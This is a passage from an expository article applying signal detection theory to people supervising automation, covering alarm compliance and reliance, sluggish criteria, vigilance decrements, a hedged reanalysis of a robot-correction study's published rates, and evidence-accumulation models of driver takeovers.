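d′_H is the person's sensitivity and d′_A is the aid's. The last term accounts for the loss from reducing the aid's evidence to an alarm or silence. Without it, the formula would describe a pair that shared all their evidence. The pair improves most on its better member when the two are about equally sensitive. If they each have a d′ of 1, they reach about 1.3 together. If the person has a d′ of 1, adding an aid with a d′ of 0.5 brings the pair only to about 1.08, and adding one with a d′ of 2 brings it to about 2.06, hardly better than the aid alone.

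For the robot arm, the formula gives a maximum d′ of about 3.3. The ideal supervisor in the example reaches 3.2, compared with 2.93 for the alarm alone. Even a small improvement in d′ can matter a lot when misses cause large losses. The next table compares net losses, again excluding the time spent watching.

| Per 1,000 attempts | Missed failures | Needless takeovers | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
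| Supervisor without an alarm | 2.6 | 89 | 217 min |
| Taking over at every alarm and never in silence | 1.0 | 50 | 100 min |
| Supervisor with the best two criteria | 0.8 | 33 | 75 min |

The supervisor's judgment saves 25 minutes per 1,000 attempts, a quarter of the time that would be lost if a machine stopped the arm at every alarm. That saving would still have to be weighed against the cost of paying someone to watch.

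Sorkin and Woods found that designers usually choose the threshold at which the alarm performs best by itself, which is not the best threshold for the alarm and operator together. In the arm example, the difference between the two thresholds is under 1% of the cost, because the supervisor watches every attempt and sets both criteria perfectly. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from taking the operator's workload into account when choosing the threshold, since a busy operator may look at the process only when the alarm goes off.

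### Compliance and reliance

Researchers have separate names for the two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is refraining from action while it is silent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, measure both as shifts from the criterion the person uses without an alarm:

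compliance = c(no alarm system) − c(alarm)

reliance = c(silence) − c(no alarm system)

The ideal supervisor of the arm has a compliance of 1.45 and a reliance of 1.13. Compliance would be zero if the supervisor ignored the alarm, and reliance would be zero if the supervisor ignored its silence.

Meyer argued in 2004 that people's compliance with an alarm should depend on its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. Their reliance on its silence should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of silences in which nothing is wrong. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, missed failures should reduce reliance, and neither should affect the other response.

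In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and they watched a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read, reporting when it left its safe range. This failure occurred in half of the 80 test trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

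Both faulty aids were wrong in 40% of trials, but false alarms impaired performance more than misses did. Sensitivity to gauge failures was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the aid that missed failures and 2.04 with the aid that gave false alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid also tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that these students no longer trusted the aid when it was silent and were checking the gauge themselves, although the aid had never missed a failure. False alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

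The tracking result may have another explanation. Students in the false-alarm-prone group got an alarm in nine trials out of ten, so they may have read the gauge in advance because they expected to have to verify one. Their final decisions are consistent with this explanation. When the aid was correctly silent, this group left the gauge alone in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the group with the perfect aid and 82% for the group whose aid missed failures. The false alarms drew attention away from the tracking task but barely changed what students decided when the aid was silent.

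Wiczorek and colleagues removed some of these complications by using aids that made both kinds of error and giving participants a single task. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image in half of the blocks. For two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95%. For the other two, green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues either 75% or 95%. Compliance with red cues did not measurably depend on how accurate the green ones were. Reliance on green cues did depend on how accurate the red ones were, and vanished when only 75% of red cues were right, even though 90% of green cues still were. One earlier explanation for such asymmetry, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, fits this experiment poorly because both cues were visible and participants learned after every trial whether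 they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so that any doubt about the aid makes them stop trusting its green cues.

Other results favour Meyer's original view. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often complied without checking as positive predictive value rose, and more often relied without checking as negative predictive value rose. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 participants received feedback after each trial and adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence independently. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, gave people a baggage-screening aid that was right 95% of the time, and found no evidence that its false alarms hurt performance more than its misses did. Whether false alarms also reduce reliance therefore seems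 to depend on the task, and perhaps on how accurate the aid is, since Dixon and colleagues' aid was far less accurate than Bartlett's.

In one driving study, misses had a good side effect. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) tested 48 people in a simulated self-driving car whose emergency brakes missed hazards, worked perfectly or activated for no reason. The drivers had to watch for system failures. Those with less sensitive brakes were more vigilant and responded better when the system failed in a potentially fatal situation. This fits the idea that misses reduce reliance. If false alarms had reduced it just as much, drivers with oversensitive brakes should have been equally vigilant. However, these brakes aren't exactly comparable to a warning, because they acted by themselves and a false alarm stopped the car.

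More vigilance probably improves the driver's evidence, raising d′ as well as changing the criterion. The contingent-criterion model omits this effect because the supervisor's d′ in the model is the same after an alarm as in silence. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people seemed to have two ROC curves, one for each state of the alert, perhaps because they looked more carefully after a warning. They also describe a study by Ingleby in which a very accurate visual cue had the opposite effect. Participants seemed to listen less closely for the sound they had to detect, although their hearing was still more accurate than the cue.

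### Ignoring false alarms can be correct

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Under the model, a supervisor who ignores alarms has not necessarily become careless, although an owner who sees this may think so.

Suppose the arm improves until only 0.1% of attempts fail, while the alarm's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. The probability of failure after an alarm drops from 15% to 1.8%, just below the 2% threshold for taking over. Even after an alarm, the ideal supervisor then needs further evidence that slightly favors failure before taking over. This supervisor ignores 85% of false alarms, up from 46%, but also 17% of real ones. Retraining the supervisor to follow the alarm would increase the expected cost. A better sensor would help, as would an alarm threshold suited to the lower failure rate.

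### How people use an aid that is better than they are

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far people fall short of the ideal. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the split was 52 to 48. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. Participants knew how accurate the aid was, saw its verdict before each image, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. In the first and third experiments, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence as a number, and in the third, participants earned points for correct answers.

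The aid raised d′ by 0.54 on average. Bartlett and McCarley then used each person's unaided sensitivity to predict the d′ that person would have reached with each of seven possible strategies. The table shows how far each prediction exceeded the d′ that people actually reached.

| Strategy | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Average both parties' evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 1.00 |
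| Average both parties' evidence, weighted equally | 0.92 |
| Use the best two contingent criteria | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either party does | 0.46 |
| Follow whichever party is more sensitive | 0.29 |
| Follow the aid on a random 93% of trials | 0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

The fourth and fifth rows are striking because those strategies require little judgment. Most people were less sensitive than the aid, so they would have done better by copying it every time. The evidence-strength numbers apparently did not help, since people gained as much from the aid in the second experiment, where it gave only a colour.

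Random deference on 93% of trials came closest to the observed sensitivity, but participants probably weren't doing this, because it predicts much larger differences between their responses to the aid's two verdicts. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent-criterion model with both criteria free to vary, the estimates were −0.54 and 0.60, compared with optimal values of −1.19 and 1.19. Participants moved their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. At their level of sensitivity, they behaved roughly as though the aid were right 77% of the time. The responses alone can't show whether they believed the aid was about that accurate, despite the instructions and feedback, or accepted the 93% figure but gave it too little weight.

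A model in which people settle each disagreement by deferring to the aid with a fixed probability fit equally well. It did so only if that probability varied evenly from 0 to 1 across participants, which Bartlett and McCarley found implausible. The two models have different implications for supervision. If people shift a criterion, an override is informative because they override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong. Random deferral would make overrides largely unrelated to how clear the case was.

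In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested both accounts in two experiments that varied task difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their criterion too little and sometimes defer to the automation. Overrides in real-world records may therefore rest on different amounts of evidence, even when they come from the same supervisor.

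If the robot arm's supervisor moved each criterion only half as far from its unaided value as the model requires, the net loss would be 101 minutes per 1,000 attempts, compared with 75 for the ideal supervisor. Taking over at every alarm and never in silence would lose about as much time, so the supervisor's judgment would add nothing. Two-thirds of the needless takeovers would happen in silence, compared with about one-fifth for the ideal supervisor.

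People fall further short of the best possible performance as aids improve. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people used an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. They came close to the best possible performance with the worst aid, but only because the best strategy there was to ignore most of what it reported. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) extended this to 127 participants and found the largest losses when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when following the aid helps most. Meyer and Kuchar review older experiments that show the same tendency, and in which people also kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system. People appear to treat all aids as moderately useful, so they give good ones too little weight and worthless ones too much.

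### Noticing that an alarm has become worse

Choosing the right criteria requires an up-to-date estimate of the alarm's accuracy. A few more errors may be the only sign that a sensor is wearing out. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied whether people notice such declines. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches using an automated aid that was initially correct 75% or 90% of the time. After a training phase, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Over the next 100 trials, participants checked its verdicts and pressed a button if they decided the aid had become less reliable.

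Tan and colleagues calculated how far an aid's performance would have to drop for people to have a 50% chance of reporting it. After 40 trials, the drop was about 10 percentage points, whether the aid had started at 75% or 90%. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. So people were slower to report a small decline in the aid that started at 90%.

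A higher threshold could mean poorer detection or greater reluctance to report, and the fitted curves can separate the two. By the end of the 100 trials, a typical participant would wrongly report a decline in 31% of the unchanged scenarios if the aid had started at 75%, and in 9% if it had started at 90%. With a real drop of 5 points, the participant would report a decline in 68% and 55% of scenarios, respectively. Treating these as false-alarm and hit rates gives a d′ of 1.0 and a criterion of 0 for the 75% aid, and a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0.6 for the 90% aid. Participants were better at distinguishing a decline in the more reliable aid, where five extra errors per 100 trials stand out more. They reported it less readily because they required more evidence, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' interpretation that a good start makes people more conservative.

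The supervisor of the robot arm would have far less evidence that the alarm had declined. Suppose wear reduces the alarm's hit rate from 90% to 60% and leaves its false-alarm rate unchanged. A supervisor who kept the old criteria would lose a net total of about 174 minutes per 1,000 attempts. One who knew of the change would be more willing to take over when the alarm was silent and could reduce the loss to 149 minutes. But at a base rate of 1%, the only sign of the wear is that the alarm misses four failures in 1,000 attempts instead of one. Tan and colleagues' participants were looking for a decline, yet they needed about 40 trials to have an even chance of reporting one that added ten errors per 100 trials, and between 60 and 100 trials for one that added five.

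## How people's criteria and sensitivity differ from the optimum

When the base rate or the costs change, people usually move their criterion in the direction given by the cost rule, but not far enough. Engineering psychologists call this sluggish beta, after the symbol for the likelihood ratio at the criterion. Meyer and Kuchar trace it from early laboratory studies of signal detection to later work on factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection. The weak responses to alarms described above are another example.

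### Criteria that move too little

Suppose the robot arm's supervisor has a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 50 to 1, but moves the criterion only half as far from zero as the rule requires.

| Base rate p | Best c | Supervisor's c | Best H, F | Supervisor's H, F | Lowest net cost per 1,000 attempts | Supervisor's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.86 | −0.43 | 0.97, 0.44 | 0.92, 0.28 | 557 min | 638 min |
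| 1% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.74, 0.09 | 0.80, 0.12 | 217 min | 221 min |
| 0.1% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.31, 0.006 | 0.60, 0.04 | 41 min | 60 min |

This supervisor takes over too rarely when failures are common and too often when they are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the supervisor loses more time than the 50 minutes that would be lost by never intervening. The hit rate still rises with the base rate, from 0.60 to 0.92. Sluggish adjustment of the criterion alone therefore can't explain why a supervisor would miss a larger share of failures as failures become more common.

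People may adjust too little partly because adjusting fully gains them so little. At a base rate of 1%, the sluggish criterion adds about four minutes of lost time per 1,000 attempts, which is too little to notice from experience. Feedback is also uneven, because a dropped part reveals a missed failure, but a takeover ends the attempt, so the supervisor may never learn that it was unnecessary. This imbalance could encourage too many takeovers when failures are rare, but it doesn't explain why people take over too rarely when failures are common.

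A researcher can test whether people shift their criterion too little without knowing their costs. If only the base rate of failures changes, ln β should change by as much as the log odds against a failure. For example, when the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, those odds rise from 9 to 99, so ln β should rise by ln 11, or about 2.4. If people know the base rate, any smaller rise is too small, whatever their cost ratio.

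### Probability matching

In 1981, Healy and Kubovy examined probability matching as one explanation for badly placed criteria. In probability matching, people give each answer about as often as they think it is correct, so a supervisor who believes that 10% of attempts fail would take over in about 10% of attempts. Healy and Kubovy used a detection task with numbers in place of faint signals, so poor perception can't account for a badly placed criterion.

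In the notation of the model, a matching supervisor chooses the criterion at which

pH + (1 − p)F = p

Subtracting pH from both sides gives (1 − p)F = p(1 − H). Matching therefore makes needless takeovers exactly as numerous as missed failures. When both errors cost the same, the resulting criterion looks sluggish. With a d′ of 2, it compares with the best criterion as follows:

| Base rate p | Matching criterion | Best criterion with equal costs |
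|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 1.46 | 2.30 |

The matching criterion moves about two-thirds as far as it should, but this adds few errors. At a base rate of 10%, a matching supervisor is wrong in 7.8% of attempts, compared with a minimum of 7.0%. If people match, they would also fall further short of the best criterion in harder tasks. At the same base rate, the criterion moves 77% of the way to its best value if d′ is 3, but only 43% of the way if d′ is 1.

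However, the matching rule doesn't take costs into account. If a missed failure were 50 times as costly as a needless takeover, a matching supervisor would still use a criterion of 0.72 at a base rate of 10%, even though the best criterion would be −0.86. The net loss would be about 1,980 minutes per 1,000 attempts, instead of 557 with the best criterion. Strict matching therefore can't explain why people respond to costs at all. Meyer and Kuchar describe people responding too little to both base rates and costs, so matching is at most part of the explanation.

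### Rare targets

In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched cluttered images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and the same happened with simulated baggage X-rays. This low-prevalence effect worries people who run airport security and cancer screening, where almost every image is harmless. False alarms tend to fall as misses rise, which suggests that much of the effect comes from a higher criterion.

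The extra misses aren't necessarily a mistake, because the cost rule also raises the criterion when targets are rarer. Suppose one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, and missing it is 999 times as costly as a needless search. The best criterion is then zero, and a screener with a d′ of 2 should miss 16% of weapons and search 16% of harmless bags. If the same screener matched probabilities, the criterion would be 2.13 and the screener would miss 87% of weapons.

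In this example, the best criterion is zero, so a screener who moved only half as far from zero as the rule required would still be at the best criterion. Adjusting too little in general therefore doesn't cause excessive misses here. Excessive misses require people to respond more strongly to how often they find a target than to how harmful a miss would be. Screeners see every day how often targets appear, but they have probably only heard about the harm from a missed weapon.

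People also tend to end a search sooner when they rarely find anything. If weapons are spread evenly through the bags, a screener who looks at only four-fifths of each bag will find at most four-fifths of the weapons. Lowering the criterion will not recover the rest, because the screener never looked where they were. Someone who glances away from a reliable robot arm has the same problem.

### The vigilance decrement

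People often detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Psychologists now call this the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its cause. Mackworth studied it in the 1940s, when the military needed to know how long radar operators could keep watch.

According to the sensitivity account, detections decline during a long watch because sustained attention drains a limited mental resource, making signals harder to tell from noise. Others argue that watchers come to expect few signals and raise their criterion. Someone who judges the frequency of signals by the ones they notice will underestimate it, raise the criterion, and then notice even fewer. A third group attributes much of the decline to lapses, periods when the watcher takes in no evidence.

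Suppose supervisor A starts a shift with a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.5, but by the end catches only half of the failures. Each account predicts a different false-alarm rate.

| | H | F | Measured d′ | Measured c | Needless takeovers in 900 normal attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 0.69 | 0.067 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 60 |
| A requires more evidence | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 21 |
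| Failures look more like normal attempts | 0.50 | 0.067 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 60 |
| A isn't watching 28% of the time | 0.50 | 0.048 | 1.66 | 0.83 | 43 |

The measured criterion, c, rises in all three cases, although A requires more evidence in only one of them. When failures look more like normal attempts, A still takes over at the same level of evidence, 1.5 standard deviations above the normal mean. However, c is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, and it rises because that midpoint is now closer to the normal mean. Lapses reduce hits and needless takeovers by the same proportion, which lowers the calculated d′ and raises the calculated c.

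Needless takeovers are the main evidence for telling these accounts apart, but many vigilance tasks produce few such false alarms. If A's shift included only 100 normal attempts, the three accounts would predict about two, seven and five needless takeovers, and chance could easily obscure the differences. The problem is worse if the watcher makes no false alarms in 100 normal attempts at the start of a shift and none in 100 at the end. The standard correction then sets F at 0.5% both times, so a fall in H from 0.69 to 0.50 lowers the measured d′ from 3.1 to 2.6, even if the watcher has only become more reluctant to respond.

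Very obvious failures provide a better test. If their average evidence were four standard deviations above that of normal attempts, A would catch 99% of them at the start of the shift. Requiring more evidence, as in the table, would lower this only to 98%. A general loss of sensitivity that shrank every distance by a quarter would lower it to 93%. Lapses would lower it to 72%, because A would miss even obvious failures when not watching. More than one of these effects may contribute, and an experiment that mixes obvious and subtle signals can estimate all three at once.

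Telling supervisors how often failures really occur might correct a criterion that has drifted upward, but it would not restore their attention. Shorter shifts or an alarm would be more promising for that.

### Supervising a reliable or an unreliable robot

These experiments mostly asked people to detect signals, not to override a machine. An experiment published in 2025 provides a closer test. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reused its data to study when people correct a robot. In the experiment, a robot arm tried to insert coloured shapes into matching holes, and participants could push it onto a different path at any time. They were told that the robot was learning from their corrections and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full bonus.

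In the original analysis, 60 people each supervised 64 attempts. Half supervised an unreliable robot that would fail on 75% of attempts if left alone, and half supervised a reliable one that would fail on 25%. A failing robot headed for a hole of the wrong colour or for the surface of the workbench. The researchers also varied how clearly the robot's path revealed its destination, making six conditions with ten people in each.

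The group reported that people missed a larger share of failures by the unreliable robot and corrected the reliable one needlessly more often. The differences had p-values below 0.0001 and of 0.017, respectively. The formulas for d′ and c turn the published averages into the following estimates:

| | Unreliable robot | Reliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of failure | 75% | 25% |
| Missed failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |
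| Needless takeovers, as a share of non-failures | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| d′ | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| c | 0.42 | −0.31 |

Sensitivity is almost the same in the two groups. It is also high, probably in part because many participants waited until the robot had nearly finished, when its destination was plain. (Averages across people give only a rough d′, since the conversion from rates is not linear.)

The criterion appears to shift in the wrong direction between the unreliable robot and the reliable one. The odds against a failure are 1 to 3 for the unreliable robot and 3 to 1 for the reliable one, so ln β should be higher by ln 9, or 2.2, for the reliable robot. With a d′ of about 3.2, the criterion should therefore be 0.68 higher, but the criterion calculated from the published rates is 0.73 lower.

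The researchers had expected people to trust the reliable robot and miss more of its failures. They suggested that people instead held it to a high standard and stepped in at any sign of trouble, but gave the unreliable robot the benefit of the doubt. Supervisors might also have let some of the unreliable robot's failures go because they were tired, since it needed correcting in about 48 of 64 attempts.

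However, effort would need to have had a very large effect. If participants knew the base rates and followed the cost rule, those with the reliable robot treated a missed failure as about 8 times as bad as a needless takeover, while those with the unreliable robot treated it as about one-twelfth as bad. These ratios differ by a factor of about 95, although both groups had the same task and the same promise of a bonus.

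### Whether the published rates fit the counts

Each group had 30 people who made 64 attempts each, for a total of 1,920. The unreliable robot would have failed in 1,440 of these attempts and the reliable one in 480. The takeover counts calculated from these totals and the published rates do not match the number of corrections that the original analysis lists for each condition in a table about physical effort.

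| | Unreliable robot | Reliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers implied by the published rates | 1,287 | 608 |
| Takeovers in the table of counts | 1,411 | 539 |

A second check doesn't depend on these counts. The group also reported a "false omission rate", the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures, of 4.1% for the unreliable robot and 7.1% for the reliable one. Every missed failure is an uncorrected attempt, so missed failures must make up at least as large a share of uncorrected attempts as of all attempts. If people missed 11.3% of the unreliable robot's failures, and 75% of its attempts were failures, then missed failures made up 8.5% of all its attempts. Its false omission rate should therefore have been at least 8.5%, more than twice the published 4.1%. Averaging across participants doesn't remove the contradiction, because the same limit applies to each person.

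The numbers fit much better if the published missed-correction and false-omission rates have exchanged labels. People would then have missed 4.1% of the unreliable robot's failures and 7.1% of the reliable robot's. Combining these rates with the counts of takeovers gives a complete set of outcomes:

| | Unreliable robot | Reliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,381 | 446 |
| Missed failures | 59 | 34 |
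| Needless takeovers | 30 | 93 |
| Correct non-interventions | 450 | 1,347 |
| Needless takeovers, as a share of non-failures | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| d′ | 3.27 | 2.99 |
| c | −0.10 | 0.02 |

In this reconstruction, when people did not intervene, the unreliable robot failed in 11.6% of attempts and the reliable one in 2.5%. These figures are close to the published missed-correction rates of 11.3% and 2.8%.

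The published needless-correction rates may have a similar problem, because they may be shares of takeovers rather than of non-failures. In the reconstruction, 2.1% of takeovers from the unreliable robot were needless, close to the published 2.0%. For the reliable robot, the reconstructed share is 17.3%, well above the published 9.8%, but a few very active participants could account for the gap. If four people made 20 needless takeovers each and the other 26 made 13 in total, the average of the individual percentages would be about 10%. The published standard deviation of 17 percentage points also suggests large differences between people.

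A single mistake could produce all of this. Someone may have swapped the denominators, dividing by counts of the person's actions where the label required counts of the robot's, and the reverse. The group found no significant difference in the remaining measure, labelled the share of corrections that were needless. If that measure was actually the share of non-failures that people corrected, the reconstruction predicts nearly equal values, 6.3% and 6.5%.

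With the labels exchanged, the criterion is 0.13 higher for the reliable robot. The cost rule gives a shift in the same direction but more than five times as large. The result would then be an ordinary case of sluggish beta, and the difference in missed failures would support the researchers' original expectation about trust.

The exchange is inferred from published averages and counts and has not been established as an error. The researchers may have excluded some attempts or classified them in a way that can't be seen in the summary figures. In 2026, Wang and colleagues, including three of the five original authors, repeated that people sometimes make unnecessary corrections when a robot appears more competent, and they mentioned no correction to the earlier results.

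The trial records would settle the matter if they showed, for each attempt, who was supervising, whether the robot was set to fail, and whether the person took over. Four counts for each group would then be enough to recalculate every rate, and the individual records would show whether a few people made most of the needless takeovers. Wang and colleagues link to their data-processing code and describe a dataset of 120 participants, 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections, so there may be more evidence than the original analysis used.

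Other findings, which don't depend on the disputed rates, still suggest that people were stricter with the reliable robot. When the robot moved efficiently toward its destination, people who corrected the reliable robot did so with an average of 14% of its planned path remaining, compared with 5% for the unreliable one. The reliable robot's motion had also departed less from the correct goal when people corrected it, averaging 0.0051 on the researchers' measure of departure, compared with 0.0078 for the unreliable one.

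The mix of corrections may explain part of the second difference. Needless takeovers make up a larger share of corrections with the reliable robot, and they should score low on this measure because the robot is on its way to the correct hole. But even if every needless takeover scored zero, the mix in the reconstruction would lower the average only from 0.0078 to about 0.0066. The researchers treated all 1,950 corrections as independent although many came from the same people, which they acknowledge may have exaggerated the statistical significance. Participants may have stepped in sooner with the reliable robot without being more likely to step in overall.

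## Detecting failures that develop over time

A supervisor who steps in early may catch no more failures than one who waits, but may prevent more of the damage. The single-judgement model can't represent that difference because it treats supervision as a series of separate occasions, each with one value of the evidence and one decision. A person who watches a robot continuously gets no signal that a trial has begun. If the robot's grip slips, the evidence grows as the part tilts, and the supervisor can always wait a moment and look again. An analyst who recorded only whether the supervisor took over would count a hit even if the part had already fallen to the floor, when taking over was no more useful than missing the failure.

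### How small error rates add up

Suppose a supervisor judges the robot afresh at every control step and, when nothing is wrong, has a probability f of taking over at each one. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one needless takeover in T steps is

1 − (1 − f)^T

| Needless takeovers per step, f | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
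| 0.001 | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

A supervisor who is wrong on one normal step in a thousand would therefore interrupt 39% of normal attempts that last 500 steps. Supervisor A from the earlier examples interrupts 6.7% of normal attempts. To match that rate over 500 separate judgements, A would need a false-alarm rate per step, f, of about 0.00014, and so would have to take over only when the evidence is at least 3.6 standard deviations above the normal mean, instead of 1.5.

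With a d′ of 2 at each step, A would then respond to a failure on only 5% of the steps in which it was visible. But A gets many chances to respond to a failure that lasts, and would have responded to half of such failures after about 14 steps, so a strict criterion on each step mainly delays takeovers.

In practice, steps are not independent. If a shadow makes a secure grip look loose for 50 steps, the supervisor has closer to one chance to make a mistake than 50. For a given f, needless takeovers and hits therefore both accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts.

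### Accumulating evidence to a boundary

Judging each step separately wastes evidence, because ten slightly worrying steps in a row are more alarming than one. In evidence-accumulation models, a person adds up the evidence over time and acts when the total reaches a boundary. The corresponding mathematical problem, called quickest change detection, is to notice that a process has changed as soon as possible without too many false alarms.

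Page proposed a simple rule for this in 1954, for inspecting factory output. Let d be the sensitivity of a single reading and x its evidence, so that the logarithm of its likelihood ratio is d·x, as before. The supervisor keeps a running total S and updates it after each reading:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + d·x)

The supervisor takes over when S reaches a boundary h. Each reading lowers S by d²/2 on average during normal operation and raises it by the same average amount during a failure. S never falls below zero, so a long period of normal operation can't offset the evidence of a later failure. The boundary has the same role as ln β in a single judgement, since it sets how large the combined likelihood ratio must be.

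Suppose the robot arm's supervisor takes ten independent readings a second, each with a d of 0.5. A standard approximation gives the following results for normal attempts that last 50 seconds, and for failures that begin when the total is at zero:

| Boundary h | Average delay in detecting a failure | Average time between false alarms | Normal attempts interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 s | 74 s | 49% |
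| 6 | 4.5 s | 9.5 min | 8% |
| 8 | 6.1 s | 71 min | 1% |

Raising the boundary h by 2 adds about 1.6 seconds to the delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by seven or eight. In general, the delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the time between false alarms grows roughly as e^h. Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms must be very rare, no other rule has a much shorter worst-case average delay than Page's.

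A higher boundary reduces needless takeovers but delays necessary ones. Suppose ten attempts in 1,000 fail and a needless takeover wastes one minute. The best boundary is about 8.4 if each second of delay in a failing attempt also wastes one minute, and about 6.1 if each second wastes ten minutes. The difference is about ln 10, which is also how much ln β* would fall in the single-judgement model if missed failures became ten times as harmful. A deadline matters even more than a steady loss of time. If a part falls five seconds after it starts to slip, a supervisor with a boundary of 8 will often be too late.

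During a failure, evidence builds up at a rate of d²/2 per reading, and this rate takes the place of d′. Sixteen readings with a d of 0.5 together give a d′ of 2.0, just as several independent gauges give a higher d′ than one. A supervisor with poor evidence can therefore still be highly accurate, but has to wait longer. If d fell to 0.25 and the supervisor reset the boundary to keep false alarms 9.5 minutes apart, the average delay would rise from 4.5 to 13.5 seconds.

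### Drivers and silent steering failures

Driving researchers call a failure silent when the automation does not announce it. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied how quickly people notice such failures. Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car as it steered itself round a bend at about 18 miles per hour. They had to keep it on the road and could take over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

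Each trial lasted 15 seconds. Between 5 and 9 seconds in, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little. The researchers measured the severity of a failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing, which ranged from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds. They used 28 failures, repeating four of them to measure how much each person's responses varied. In half the trials, participants also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button when they heard a target letter, and kept count of the targets.

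Mole and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the responses of 19 participants, having excluded one who kept moving the wheel during automated driving. Its average predictions for the four repeated failures, without the letter task, are:

| Time until the car would leave the road | Time from failure to takeover | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
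| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Each extra second before the car would leave the road added about 0.64 seconds to the response time and 0.36 seconds to the safety margin. Drivers therefore had neither a fixed reaction time, which would make the middle column constant, nor a fixed safety margin, which would make the last column constant. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the error they see, so a small error over a long time has the same effect as a large error over a short one.

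The sizes of the steering errors fit this idea. At the average moment of takeover, the car was pointing about 5 degrees off course in the most severe of the four failures and less than 2 degrees off in the most gradual. However, a car's heading error adds up to sideways drift, which the drivers could see directly. The response times alone can't show whether drivers added up the error mentally or responded to the drift they saw.

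The letter task reduced the time left at takeover by about 0.1 seconds and probably made responses about 10% more variable. Both effects were small compared with the ordinary variation in responses. About 61% of the variation in the model's predictions came from differences between the same driver's trials, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. A supervisor's average response time therefore poorly predicts how quickly they will respond in any particular takeover.

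Mole and colleagues used the model to predict how often new drivers would take over with less than half a second left, which they treated as too late. When a failure gives the driver two seconds, the model predicts late takeovers in 1.3% of cases without the letter task and 4.4% with it. They regard these figures as a best case because their participants met failures constantly and had little else to look at. They also calculate that one more second of delay would take the car out of its lane more than 75% of the time in typical cases where the automation fails to follow a bend on a rural road or motorway.

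Because every trial contained a failure, the experiment gives little evidence about false alarms. Drivers took over before the failure began in 2.5% of trials, after 5 to 9 seconds of normal driving. At that rate they would interrupt working automation about once every four minutes, although people who expect a failure every 15 seconds are probably more ready to take over than ordinary drivers. Slower responses during the letter task could mean that evidence built up more slowly or that drivers set a higher boundary. Comparing the rate of early takeovers with and without the task would help distinguish these explanations, since a higher boundary should make early takeovers rarer.

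### Models of when drivers brake

Accumulation models also describe braking. In McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues' *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021), 64 people supervised a simulated car that followed another by one second at 65 miles per hour. In some drives the car ahead braked, and in others it changed lanes, revealing a stalled vehicle. Half of the participants received an alert.

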